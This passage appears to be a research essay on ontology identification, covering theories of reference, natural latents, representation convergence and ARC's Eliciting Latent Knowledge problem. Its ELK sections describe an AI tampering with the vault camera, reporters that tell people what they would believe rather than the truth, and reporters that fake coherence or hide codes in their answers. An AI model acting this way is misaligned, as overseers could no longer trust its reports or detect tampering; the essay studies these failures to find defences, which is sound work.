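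In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is certain to exist. They consider an old model and a new one that assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. In both models, the observations must be independent once the hidden variable's value is known. They prove that the old variable is a function of every new variable that meets this condition if and only if each observation alone determines the old variable. The theorem also has an approximate version.

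The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets this condition, because measuring any large enough part of the gas reveals the temperature of the whole. Whether a stone is diamond may meet it too, since a chip from either end would show what the stone is made of. The lamp in the sealed room does not meet it, because no reading reveals whether the lamp is on. The theorem does not cover the five-square corridor either, because the two models make different predictions about when the agent will reach the far end. An agent that changes models because the old one predicted badly can use the guarantee only for observations for which the two models still make the same predictions.

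## Reference by naturalness

De Blanc's algorithm can't determine which of the lamp's two states is "on", because both maps fit perfectly. Putnam argued that whole languages have the same problem. Williams (2005) illustrates the argument in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* with someone called Billy. Suppose "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. That change alone would make "Billy is running" false, since buildings don't run. But if we also reinterpret "is running" so that it applies to the Taj Mahal exactly when Billy runs, the sentence is true in the same situations as before.

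This works for all terms at once. Let $\pi$ be a permutation, a rule that reshuffles the things in the world. If a name referred to $a$, it now refers to $\pi(a)$. If a predicate applied to the things in a set $F$, it now applies to the set $\pi(F)$, which contains $\pi(x)$ for every $x$ in $F$. Since

$$\pi(a) \in \pi(F) \iff a \in F$$

a sentence that joins the name to the predicate has the same truth value as before. So does every more complicated sentence. If an interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, "London" might as well refer to Sydney.

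An agent's goal can survive this kind of reshuffling, because a state's utility depends on which whole statements are true of it, not on what each word refers to. If the reshuffling covers every state the agent can consider, each state keeps its utility. Interpretations that agree with the ordinary one only about the statements people have checked so far are dangerous, because they can disagree with it about any state the agent has yet to produce.

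### Diamond until 2030

The category "diamond until 2030, glass afterwards", or diaglass for short, is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things before a certain time and blue things after it. All the diamonds that programmers can show an agent today are also diaglass. An agent that aims to make diaglass would therefore pass every test until 2030, although it might start saving sand to make glass later.

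Lewis's reply to Putnam also deals with diaglass. He holds that the correct interpretation of a language is the best theory of how people use it, and that a good theory is simple as well as accurate. But a theory's simplicity depends on its vocabulary. A physicist could invent a predicate meaning "is such that my whole theory is true" and reduce the theory to the claim that something satisfies it. Lewis therefore measures simplicity in a vocabulary whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, which he expects fundamental physics to discover. The shorter any other property's definition in this vocabulary, the more natural it is. The best interpretation balances how well it fits usage against how natural its referents are.

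In logical notation, the definition of diaglass is

$$(\text{before 2030} \wedge \text{diamond}) \vee (\neg\,\text{before 2030} \wedge \text{glass})$$

Suppose it takes 20 symbols to define diamond, 30 to define glass and 10 to define "before 2030". Diaglass, which is diamond before 2030 and glass from then on, takes 74, because its definition uses "before 2030" twice and adds four connectives. Both categories fit every sample, so "diamond" refers to the one with the shorter definition, which is diamond. The same rule usually excludes Putnam's reshuffled interpretations, because "is the image under $\pi$ of something that runs" takes longer to define than "runs".

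Williams points out that this isn't guaranteed, because a reshuffling could exploit a symmetry. For example, mathematicians could swap $i$ and $-i$ throughout the complex numbers without making anything more complicated. Naturalness also doesn't help with the lamp, since "on" and "off" have exactly the same role in the agent's model.

Philosophers call a property a reference magnet if terms tend to refer to it when usage alone would leave a tie. Reference magnets would explain some of what people say about the history of science. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) describes Hartry Field's example of the word "mass". Physicists before Einstein used the word in a way that fitted both rest mass and relativistic mass, which includes energy of motion. Physicists now usually mean rest mass, which they find more interesting, and it seems right that Newton was talking about rest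 mass too.

### A price for errors

As an instruction to an agent, the theory is to bind the goal to the simplest category in the learned model that fits the examples. One way to make this precise is to choose the category $C$ with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(C) = L_M(C) + \lambda\, e(C)$$

$L_M(C)$ is the length of the shortest definition of $C$ in the vocabulary of the model $M$, $e(C)$ is the number of examples $C$ misclassifies, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each error. Hopefully, a good model will already contain a category for diamond, because that category helps predict what stones do. The agent could then define diamond very briefly.

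This rule settles some questions that the samples leave open. "Diamond from the Earth's mantle" has a longer definition than "diamond", so factory-made diamonds count as diamonds, which removes part of the qua problem. Carbon-14 also counts as carbon, because "six protons" is shorter than "six protons but not eight neutrons".

The price $\lambda$ determines how the agent treats mistakes in its examples. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 stones, calling half of them diamonds, and three of those are really cubic zirconia. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose it takes 15 symbols to list a stone as an exception. The last column assumes the same proportions in a larger sample:

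| Category | Cost with 1,000 stones | Cost with 100,000 stones |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 5 + 500 = 505 | 5 + 50,000 = 50,005 |
| Diamond | 20 + 3 = 23 | 20 + 300 = 320 |
| Diamond, or on a list of mislabelled stones | 65 + 0 = 65 | 4,520 + 0 = 4,520 |
| Whatever these people would call diamond | 200 + 0 = 200 | 200 + 0 = 200 |

With 1,000 stones, the agent chooses diamond for any price between about 0.03 and 15. That is a much more comfortable range than the cluster rule allowed for its threshold. But with 100,000 stones and a price of 1, the agent chooses whatever people would call diamond, and it can then achieve its goal by fooling them. A price below 0.6 would prevent this, but any fixed price fails once the sample is large enough, because the mistakes keep adding up while the description of the people stays the same length. (Simplicity penalties on a reporter, a model that answers questions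 about what another model knows, raise a similar problem.)

Giving naturalness too much weight is also dangerous. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers considers whether naturalness could override what well-informed people judge their words to mean. "Europe" might then refer to a rectangle, since a rectangle is much simpler than the region on the map, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers finds this clearly unattractive, and points out that the evidence for reference magnets comes from people's own judgements. For example, people who knew about both gold and fool's gold decided for themselves that "gold" meant only the element.

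He prefers a weaker view, on which naturalness matters mainly because speakers intend to refer to something natural. This intention is stronger for "mass" than for "weight", and weaker still for "Canberra". Programmers could follow his suggestion by setting a separate penalty for each term, high for "Europe" and lower for "diamond". They would still have to judge the cases that matter, and could do so only after learning what the agent had discovered.

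### Shoes and sealing wax

Diamond is an unusually easy case for Lewis because its definition needs only a few facts about atoms. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, admits to having no idea how to define "shoes and string and sealing wax" in the vocabulary of microphysics. Defining a shoe would require defining feet, and probably the intentions of shoemakers as well.

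Long definitions also cause trouble if physics turns out to be deeper than expected. Suppose physicists find so many layers of particles beneath quarks that every definition becomes 100 times as long. With 1,000 labelled stones and a weight of 1, diamond now has a penalty of 2,003 and solid has a penalty of 1,000. The agent would switch to making anything solid, although nothing about the stones had changed. Programmers could let definitions build on one another, so that each new layer of physics adds to the penalty only once, but they would have to abandon the measure that Williams attributes to Lewis.

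Williams uses the same weakness to build a stranger rival to the ordinary interpretation. Suppose a community's most obvious beliefs are consistent and don't require infinitely many things to exist. A theorem of the logician Leon Henkin implies that some interpretation makes all these beliefs true while every word is about numbers. Someone could write this interpretation out as a very long list. Adding layers beneath the quarks lengthens the ordinary interpretation but not the list. So in a world with enough layers, Lewis's measure would favour the list, and people's names for each other would refer to numbers. Williams sees no reason to be confident that our world isn't like this.

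In his 2011 paper, Williams examines three repairs. One is to accept that chemistry and biology have perfectly natural properties of their own. This would shorten the definition of diamond, but it requires a large claim about the structure of the world just to solve a problem about language, and it still doesn't define shoes.

Another is to take comparisons as basic, so that green is simply more natural than grue, without any measure of length. But the agent has to rank whole interpretations, and comparisons between single properties may not add up to a ranking. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ interpret three words, with the most natural referent first:

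| Word | Ranking |
|---|---|
| "Rock" | $A$, $B$, $C$ |
| "Tree" | $B$, $C$, $A$ |
| "Human" | $C$, $A$, $B$ |

$A$ beats $B$ on two of the three words, $B$ beats $C$ on two, and $C$ beats $A$ on two, so there is no best interpretation.

The remaining repair is to measure definitions in an ordinary language such as English, which already has a word for shoes. Williams objects that this choice is arbitrary and can give wrong results. If French speakers used "vert" for a slightly bluer range of colours than "green", the English measure would pull the reference of "vert" towards green. The rule for agents has a similar problem because it measures definitions in whatever vocabulary the agent's model happens to have.

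### Natural properties and conventions

Even Lewis's choice of perfectly natural properties may be a convention. Williams adapts an argument of Field's about two theorists, Sandy and Cate. Sandy measures definitions in Lewis's vocabulary, while Cate uses one whose basic predicates stand for reshuffled properties. On Cate's theory, "Billy" might refer to the Taj Mahal, but she and Sandy agree about when each whole sentence is true. If that is all anyone needs from a theory of reference, the choice between their theories is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

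Williams allows that some conventions are better than others. A country could have drivers switch sides of the road at midday, but one stopped watch would cause chaos. Cate's theory seems needlessly complicated in the same way, but it is more complicated only if we measure complexity in Sandy's vocabulary, and Cate and Sandy disagree about which vocabulary to use. To avoid this circularity, Williams turns to Ted Sider's view that the best way to think about the world is in concepts that match its structure.

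This convention is harmless for an agent, because agents built by Sandy and Cate would agree on the utility of every state and make the same stones. But a vocabulary that treats diaglass as basic can change which states the agent tries to bring about. Field's argument does not show that choosing such a vocabulary would be merely a matter of convention.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem offers a kind of naturalness that doesn't involve the length of a definition. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden, or latent, variable $\Lambda$ natural, with respect to two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets the theorem's two conditions on the old variable:

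- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so someone who knows $\Lambda$ can't use one observation to improve a prediction of the other.
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 1,000 flips and $X_2$ the rest, and let $\Lambda$ be the coin's bias $p$, which is its probability of landing heads. Mediation holds exactly, because flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. Redundancy holds approximately. The share of heads in either half gives an estimate of the bias, and the standard error of this estimate is

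$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

Either half therefore gives the bias to within about 0.016, and the other half adds little.

To see why such a variable always translates, let $\Lambda_A$ be a natural latent in the agent's old model. Suppose the new model makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains them with a different variable, $\Lambda_B$, which also satisfies mediation. Fix the value of $\Lambda_B$. The two observations are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of $\Lambda_B$ allows only one value of $\Lambda_A$, which means $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$. This function is the translation map. The agent can check it by using $f_1$ to calculate $\Lambda_A$ from $X_1$.

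Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. The new model could use $X_1$ as its latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially satisfies mediation. The guarantee must hold for every possible new model, including this one, so $X_1$ alone must determine $\Lambda_A$. By the same argument, $X_2$ alone must also determine $\Lambda_A$.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version by asking whether heads or tails came up more often in 1,000 flips. Two batches from the same coin nearly always give the same answer, unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the other. (A single flip of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty.) The theorem guarantees that any variable that satisfies mediation determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

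Natural latents don't always exist. A mother's height and her adult daughter's height are correlated, and a model might explain this by their genes and upbringing. But nobody can work out those genes and that upbringing from one height, so redundancy fails, and a different model could explain the same heights with a variable that doesn't translate into the first model's. The total amount of diamond in the universe isn't a natural latent either, since no single place reveals how much there is elsewhere. But the material of each stone may be a natural latent, and the agent could add up the stones that are diamond.

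### Do different networks learn the same categories?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many minds to use natural latents, but they don't prove it. Any variable that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information as the natural latent, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to keep only the natural latent. They also note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have narrowed down the possible referents before they hear the word.

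In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this model of reality, more capable networks should also resemble brain activity more closely. For a goal, the resemblance that matters is to people, because two networks could agree with each other and still lack our concept of diamond.

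Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is, partly because they measure it differently. To measure neighbour overlap, they might take a picture of a diamond, find the ten other pictures that each of two networks represents most similarly to it, and count how many are on both lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the two networks' similarities among all the inputs at once and gives a score from 0 to 1.

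Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the apparent convergence is a statistical effect of using larger networks and picking the best match among many layers. After they corrected for this, neighbour overlap still increased with network size, but most of the increase in CKA disappeared. They conclude that networks converge only on which inputs are close neighbours.

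Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute that conclusion. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), networks also converge on the large-scale pattern of which inputs are related, but the convergence is much weaker when the test requires numerical distances to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the increase in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very strict kind of agreement, while neighbour overlap tests one of the weakest kinds.

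Convergence may also depend on which part of a network's processing researchers examine. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between language models before they reach a decision but only 0.274 afterwards. This is encouraging for ontology identification if the agent forms its category for diamond while perceiving its surroundings, but less so if it forms the category later, while choosing what to do.

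A more basic objection is that similar representations needn't be about the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept. Suppose two networks both represent cubic zirconia as very similar to diamond. Their neighbour overlap could be perfect even if only one of them distinguishes the two stones. The evidence gives some reason to expect that programmers could find ordinary diamonds in many different models. It is much weaker evidence about where those models draw the boundary, and an agent looking for an easier substitute would exploit that boundary.

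### Simplicity in which language?

Diaglass seemed complicated because its definition mentioned a date, but whether a definition needs a date depends on which words are basic. A language could have basic words for diaglass and for its opposite, glassdia, which is glass until 2030 and diamond afterwards. Speakers of that language would need a date to define diamond, as diaglass before 2030 and glassdia from then on.

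A standard theorem about programming languages limits how much the choice of language matters. If two languages can each express every program, the shortest definitions of a category in the two languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Large differences in simplicity therefore remain when the language changes. But the gap between diamond and diaglass was only 54 symbols, and a translating program could easily be longer.

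A better defence is that the agent also uses its sense of simplicity to make predictions. If it found diaglass simpler than diamond, it would expect the stones in a safe, which had always been diaglass, to stay diaglass, and so it would predict that they would turn to glass in 2030. An agent that made many predictions of this kind would already have been wrong about earlier dates. So if an agent predicts well, its standard of simplicity is probably close to ours, at least for categories that help with prediction.

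Natural latents don't require a measure of simplicity, but they do depend on how the world is divided into observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models divide it the same way. Their theorem also doesn't exclude diaglass. Whether a stone is diaglass depends only on its material and the date, so if both carry over to the new model, a goal about diaglass carries over as faithfully as a goal about diamond. The theorem can be used to preserve a goal that the programmers have already specified, but not to determine which goal their examples were meant to illustrate.

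### Goals that aren't about natural categories

Many of the things people value don't seem to form a natural category. Suppose the goal is to fill a larder with food, and the examples are bread, carrots and mushrooms. These all consist of organic matter, but so do poisonous mushrooms. Adding poisonous mushrooms as counterexamples would help, but foods have little in common except their effects on the human body. A rule that strongly favours chemically simple categories would fill the larder with inedible things.

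People also care about things they will never observe. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who values the happiness of a stranger they have never met or thought about. In this view, human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. A latent variable can matter a great deal to people without being natural in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Someone's face and voice are both evidence of happiness, but neither determines it, since people can smile and sound cheerful when they're miserable. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI's model will contain anything that translates into happiness.

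The agent might do better if its model already had a category for people. In such a model, "what nourishes people" is a short definition of food, even though a chemical definition would be very long. But "what people would call food" is also short and fits the examples at least as well.

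## The reporter in eliciting latent knowledge

Any system that learns from people's labels could plausibly learn "what people would call food" instead of "food". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this kind of problem in a system that answers questions about a diamond. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, and it led to a public contest to solve the problem.

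### The vault

A building called the SmartVault contains a diamond, a camera and many machines for stopping thieves. Nobody knows how to operate all the machines, so an AI does it. The AI's main part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

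The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Either way, the diamond looks safe on video. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect sophisticated enough plans could get around them, and they would rather not keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself.

However, the predictor could hardly have predicted what the camera would show without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, a model that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is to train the reporter so that it never gives a clearly bad answer when the predictor has the information for a better one.

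The reporter has to find what "diamond" refers to in the predictor's state, so it needs a rule of reference. The reporter does the same job as the translation map $\phi$, which takes a state of the new ontology and returns a state of the old one. An agent could use the reporter's answers to score its plans.

### Two ways to answer

As a test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by arrows). The predictor's net might have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever is there. The people's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To translate, the reporter can go through the positions until it finds the diamond, then check which value in the people's net covers that position.

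A reporter that works like this for all the people's variables is a direct translator. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what people would conclude from them. Let $z$ be the predictor's state, $o(z)$ the actions and video, and $h(o)$ the beliefs that people would form after seeing $o$. If $q$ gives the answer to a question, the two reporters compute

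$$\text{direct translator: } q(\phi(z)) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } q(h(o(z)))$$

People wrote the training answers after watching the videos, so every training answer is $q(h(o(z)))$. The human simulator matches all of them by definition, and the direct translator matches them whenever the people were right. If the training set contains only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, both reporters score perfectly. They disagree only later, when a stronger AI finds a way to tamper that people can't detect.

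If the people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes. This is the mislabelled stones problem again. If a reporter needs a billion training answers, even one mistake in a billion might matter. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when another is clearly better, having an AI critic point out where the people might be wrong, and discarding training answers with a suspiciously large influence. They consider these errors easier to deal with than the tie, which remains even if the people never make a mistake.

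Christiano and colleagues use a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other describes a case where it fails. The case only has to be possible, not likely, so the counterexamples don't show that any of the methods would fail in practice. They admit that real predictors will be much messier than Bayes nets, but they see no reason why a good training method should fail on a tidy one.

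### Better teachers

Training the reporter on easy questions constrains what its words refer to only through usage, since the words have to fit how people use them in cases they understand. An obvious improvement is to collect answers from people who understand more.

One way to train the reporter is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer will give wrong answers. But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred, which would agree with the operator and still miss an attack that relies on facts about transistors that no person knows.

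AI assistants could help people learn those facts by doing science quickly. But the predictor acquired its knowledge without doing science. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusted its parameters until its predictions were good. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way. The second could easily cost far more to train, so people with a limited budget might never catch up with the predictor.

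The people could instead search for the Bayes net that makes the best predictions and adopt it as their own. That net may contain no variable for diamonds or robbers. The people would then be in an ontological crisis themselves, with a model that predicts well but that they can't use to tell whether the diamond is safe.

Putnam could refer to elms without recognising them because he could defer to experts. These methods also rely on deference, and they fail because the reporter may learn to imitate the experts instead of looking for elms. The same problem came up when the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for training the reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested using a series of ever more careful judges, $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$, hoping the reporter would extrapolate from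 them to the truth. But it might extrapolate only to some later judge $H(M)$, who can still miss some kinds of tampering.

### When honest translation is more complex

If better answers can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, a penalty on the reporter's complexity might. The simulator has to model everything people believe and how they reason, while the translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor, so the penalty should favour the translator. Such a penalty applies the naturalness rule, which assigns a term to the simplest category that fits the examples.

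The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator reads the predicted video, which the predictor has to produce anyway, so the simulator's complexity depends only on the people. The direct translator's complexity depends on how different the predictor's concepts are from the people's, and that difference has no obvious limit.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. In their example, people live in such a world and see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They explain these counts in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor has learned the true rules and tracks individual cells.

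The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. The human simulator has to store the people's rules for how objects behave. The length of the patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas the length of the rules grows more slowly. For simplicity, suppose that there are five kinds of object, that a pattern takes one bit per cell, and that the people's rules take 10,000 bits however large the objects are:

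| Cells in each pattern | Bits for the direct translator | Bits for the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

With small objects, the penalty selects the direct translator by a wide margin. Beyond 2,000 cells, it selects the human simulator, even though the people and the laws of their world are the same. Training a separate reporter for each question changes the size at which this switch happens but doesn't prevent it, because the pattern for a single object can be as large as we like.

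In our world, the extra cells would be layers of physics between people's idea of a solid object and whatever the predictor uses. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They take more seriously the possibility that a predictor uses concepts that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. Researchers already can't explain parts of existing language models, so honest translation could be complicated even without exotic physics. A human simulator might also be simpler than the table indicates, because a good predictor probably contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse.

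### Penalties on time and on generality

Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computing time much more hopeful than a penalty on complexity. To answer a question, a human simulator has to compute what people would infer from the whole video, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, looking up the answer may be slow as well. Hard puzzles in the training set would slow down the human simulator, but some of them, such as an encrypted message, would defeat the direct translator too. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make honest translation faster than human simulation.

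"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for working with too many different predictors. A direct translator is like a dictionary for one language. It might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, but this check would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A human simulator works with anything that outputs a video.

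This is a sensible requirement for a theory of reference, because what a term picks out in a model should depend on the details of that model. But a human simulator can game the requirement by storing a description of the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers when it is paired with a different one. This adds little to the simulator's length when the predictor has a short description, as in the Game of Life, where the predictor is a couple of rules applied to a huge number of cells. The hardest cases for this penalty are therefore those where honest translation is long and the predictor is short.

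### A place in the causal order

The predictor computes what will happen in the room before it computes the video. A direct translator needs only the earlier results, so a penalty for relying on later ones should count against a human simulator. The causal-historical rule required a similar choice, because the stone, rather than the light reaching the lens, had to count as the cause of a photograph.

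Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. A human simulator can't answer until the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the rip.

Now suppose the robber first tampers with the camera, makes sure that nobody will ever be able to tell, and plans to steal the diamond only if this works. Just after the tampering, he may or may not go on to take the diamond, but people will think it is safe either way. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favour a reporter that uses it. For this reporter, "safe" refers to a disjunction,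 much as "diamond" could refer to "diamond until 2030, glass afterwards".

One of the prize-winning ideas tests causal order by intervention. Someone picks a question and a new answer to it, such as "the diamond is gone" instead of "the diamond is there". An algorithm makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give the new answer, and the predictor recomputes everything that depends on the change. People then check whether the reporter's other answers make sense. If "diamond" refers to the right variable, removing the diamond should also change the answers about the robber's bag and the pedestal.

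The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that passes this test dishonestly. It uses one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates people. If something has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates people who are imagining that situation. The smallest change that produces the new answer is then a change to the signal, and the reporter's other answers remain plausible. Similarly, the unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms did the algorithm's work themselves instead of finding it in the network.

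### Coherence

A human simulator handles each video separately, so its answers may form odd patterns across many videos. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault AI has, on average, a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. But some plans repeatedly access a particular place in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering. People can see the memory accesses but think they are harmless.

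About half of these plans therefore lead to a video in which the diamond looks safe. People watching such a video would consider it equally likely that the AI stopped the robber and that it tampered with the camera, and very unlikely that it did both, because either one would be enough to explain the video. Across all of these plans, the two reporters give the following rates:

| | Tampering | Robber stopped | Both, as reported | Both, if independent |
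|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

For the human simulator, each event makes the other much less likely because of how people reason about videos, though nothing in the vault connects them. A penalty for such patterns would favour the direct translator.

Requiring coherence is different from requiring that each answer fit usage, since the human simulator always answers exactly as people would have. But a bad reporter can also learn to look coherent. It can start from the human simulator's answers, find the pairs of events that would show a suspicious pattern, and adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. To do this, it needs to know where people's expectations are wrong. It might learn that from a model only twice as large as the people's own, which would take far less computation to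 run than a predictor a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues think some cheating strategy probably always exists, because otherwise coherence alone would be enough to determine the truth. They are much less sure that cheating would always take little computation, and describe their argument as far from watertight.

One of the approaches that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents as most promising combines coherence with a description. If the predictor works with quarks, people can't define diamond in its terms, but they can describe it as an arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. The training process would then look for an arrangement that fits. This is close to Lewis's method, and it could keep the reporter short, because a few facts may be enough to single out diamond and the rest can serve as a check. But "what people take to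 be diamond" also seems to be rare, hard and sparkly. The description has to exclude it, and nobody has found a simple way to make sure that it does.

### Continuity, usefulness and history

Other entrants in the contest proposed constraints that philosophers of reference have discussed less, such as continuity. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to raise a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, this takes about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator answers that the diamond is missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. It might therefore help to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only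 slightly.

But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it represents. Honest answers would then change sharply, and the penalty would count against them.

Another proposal is to reward the reporter when an auxiliary AI can reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers, on the idea that honest answers should be useful. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The answers would then carry a lot of information about the predictor's state without being true.

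A third group of entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more advanced than the last, and adapting the reporter at every step. For a simple predictor, honest translation may well be the easiest method. If each step is small enough, updating an honest reporter should also be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. This is in effect causal-historical reference, because "diamond" keeps its referent through an unbroken chain of updates.

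The chain can break when a predictor starts using a new method of prediction alongside its old one. In the Game of Life, it might first predict in terms of objects, then start simulating some regions cell by cell. Even if the predictor rarely uses the new method at first, an honest reporter has to learn a whole new dictionary for it, and simulating people may be simpler. The result could be a reporter that translates what the predictor works out by the old method and simulates people for the rest. A model trained to be honest early on may therefore not stay honest as it grows.

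### Cheap truth

So far, I have treated the direct translator as an honest reporter and the human simulator as a dishonest one. A logician might object that honesty isn't enough. In logic, an interpretation assigns things to the words of a language, and a model of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes them true. Here the sentences are the teacher's answers, and their words could refer to parts of the predictor's state. Training the reporter is then a search for a model of the teacher's answers.

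Suppose we could guarantee that the reporter is honest, meaning that it uses a dictionary from words to parts of the predictor's state to work out which sentences are true, and reports them unaltered. The teacher is the only source of feedback, so training will still favour a dictionary that makes the teacher right. If the predictor has a variable for whether people will think there is a diamond, "There is a diamond" can refer to that variable. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the reporter will then say that there is a diamond, which is true according to its dictionary.

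When people learn to translate between two living languages, speakers of both can point out mistakes. The predictor provides no such feedback, so reading its state is more like deciphering hieroglyphs without the Rosetta Stone, where any interpretation that makes the text sensible may look like success.

An honest reporter doesn't even need a model of people inside the predictor. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") has a model that logicians know how to construct. A reporter could work out what the teacher would say, then use the predictor's parts to build a dictionary that makes that answer true. It could build a new dictionary for every question. A penalty on computing time might lead it to reuse a dictionary, but it would still have no reason to choose the one we intended.

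This also means that translating and simulating are not sharply distinct. If $\phi'(z)$ stands for $h(o(z))$, the beliefs that people would form after seeing what the predictor expects, then the human simulator's answer is $q(\phi'(z))$. This has the same form as the direct translator's answer, so $\phi'$ is also a translation map. It is the wrong map because "diamond" doesn't mean "what people would take for a diamond", and only a theory of reference can justify that claim.

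### How far this repeats Putnam's argument

Putnam used his reshuffled interpretations to argue not only that reference is uncertain, but also that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could ever carry out, can't be false. His reason was that some interpretation makes the theory true and nothing marks that interpretation as wrong. The human simulator applies the same idea to the vault, where it counts as true whatever people would believe after watching the video and thinking as hard as they can. By that standard, a fake diamond counts as a diamond if people could never tell from the video that it was fake.

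Putnam also argued that any further condition, for example that words refer to whatever causes their use, is just more theory, another sentence whose words need interpreting. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to satisfy the condition itself, whether or not anyone has stated it, rather than make a sentence stating the condition true.

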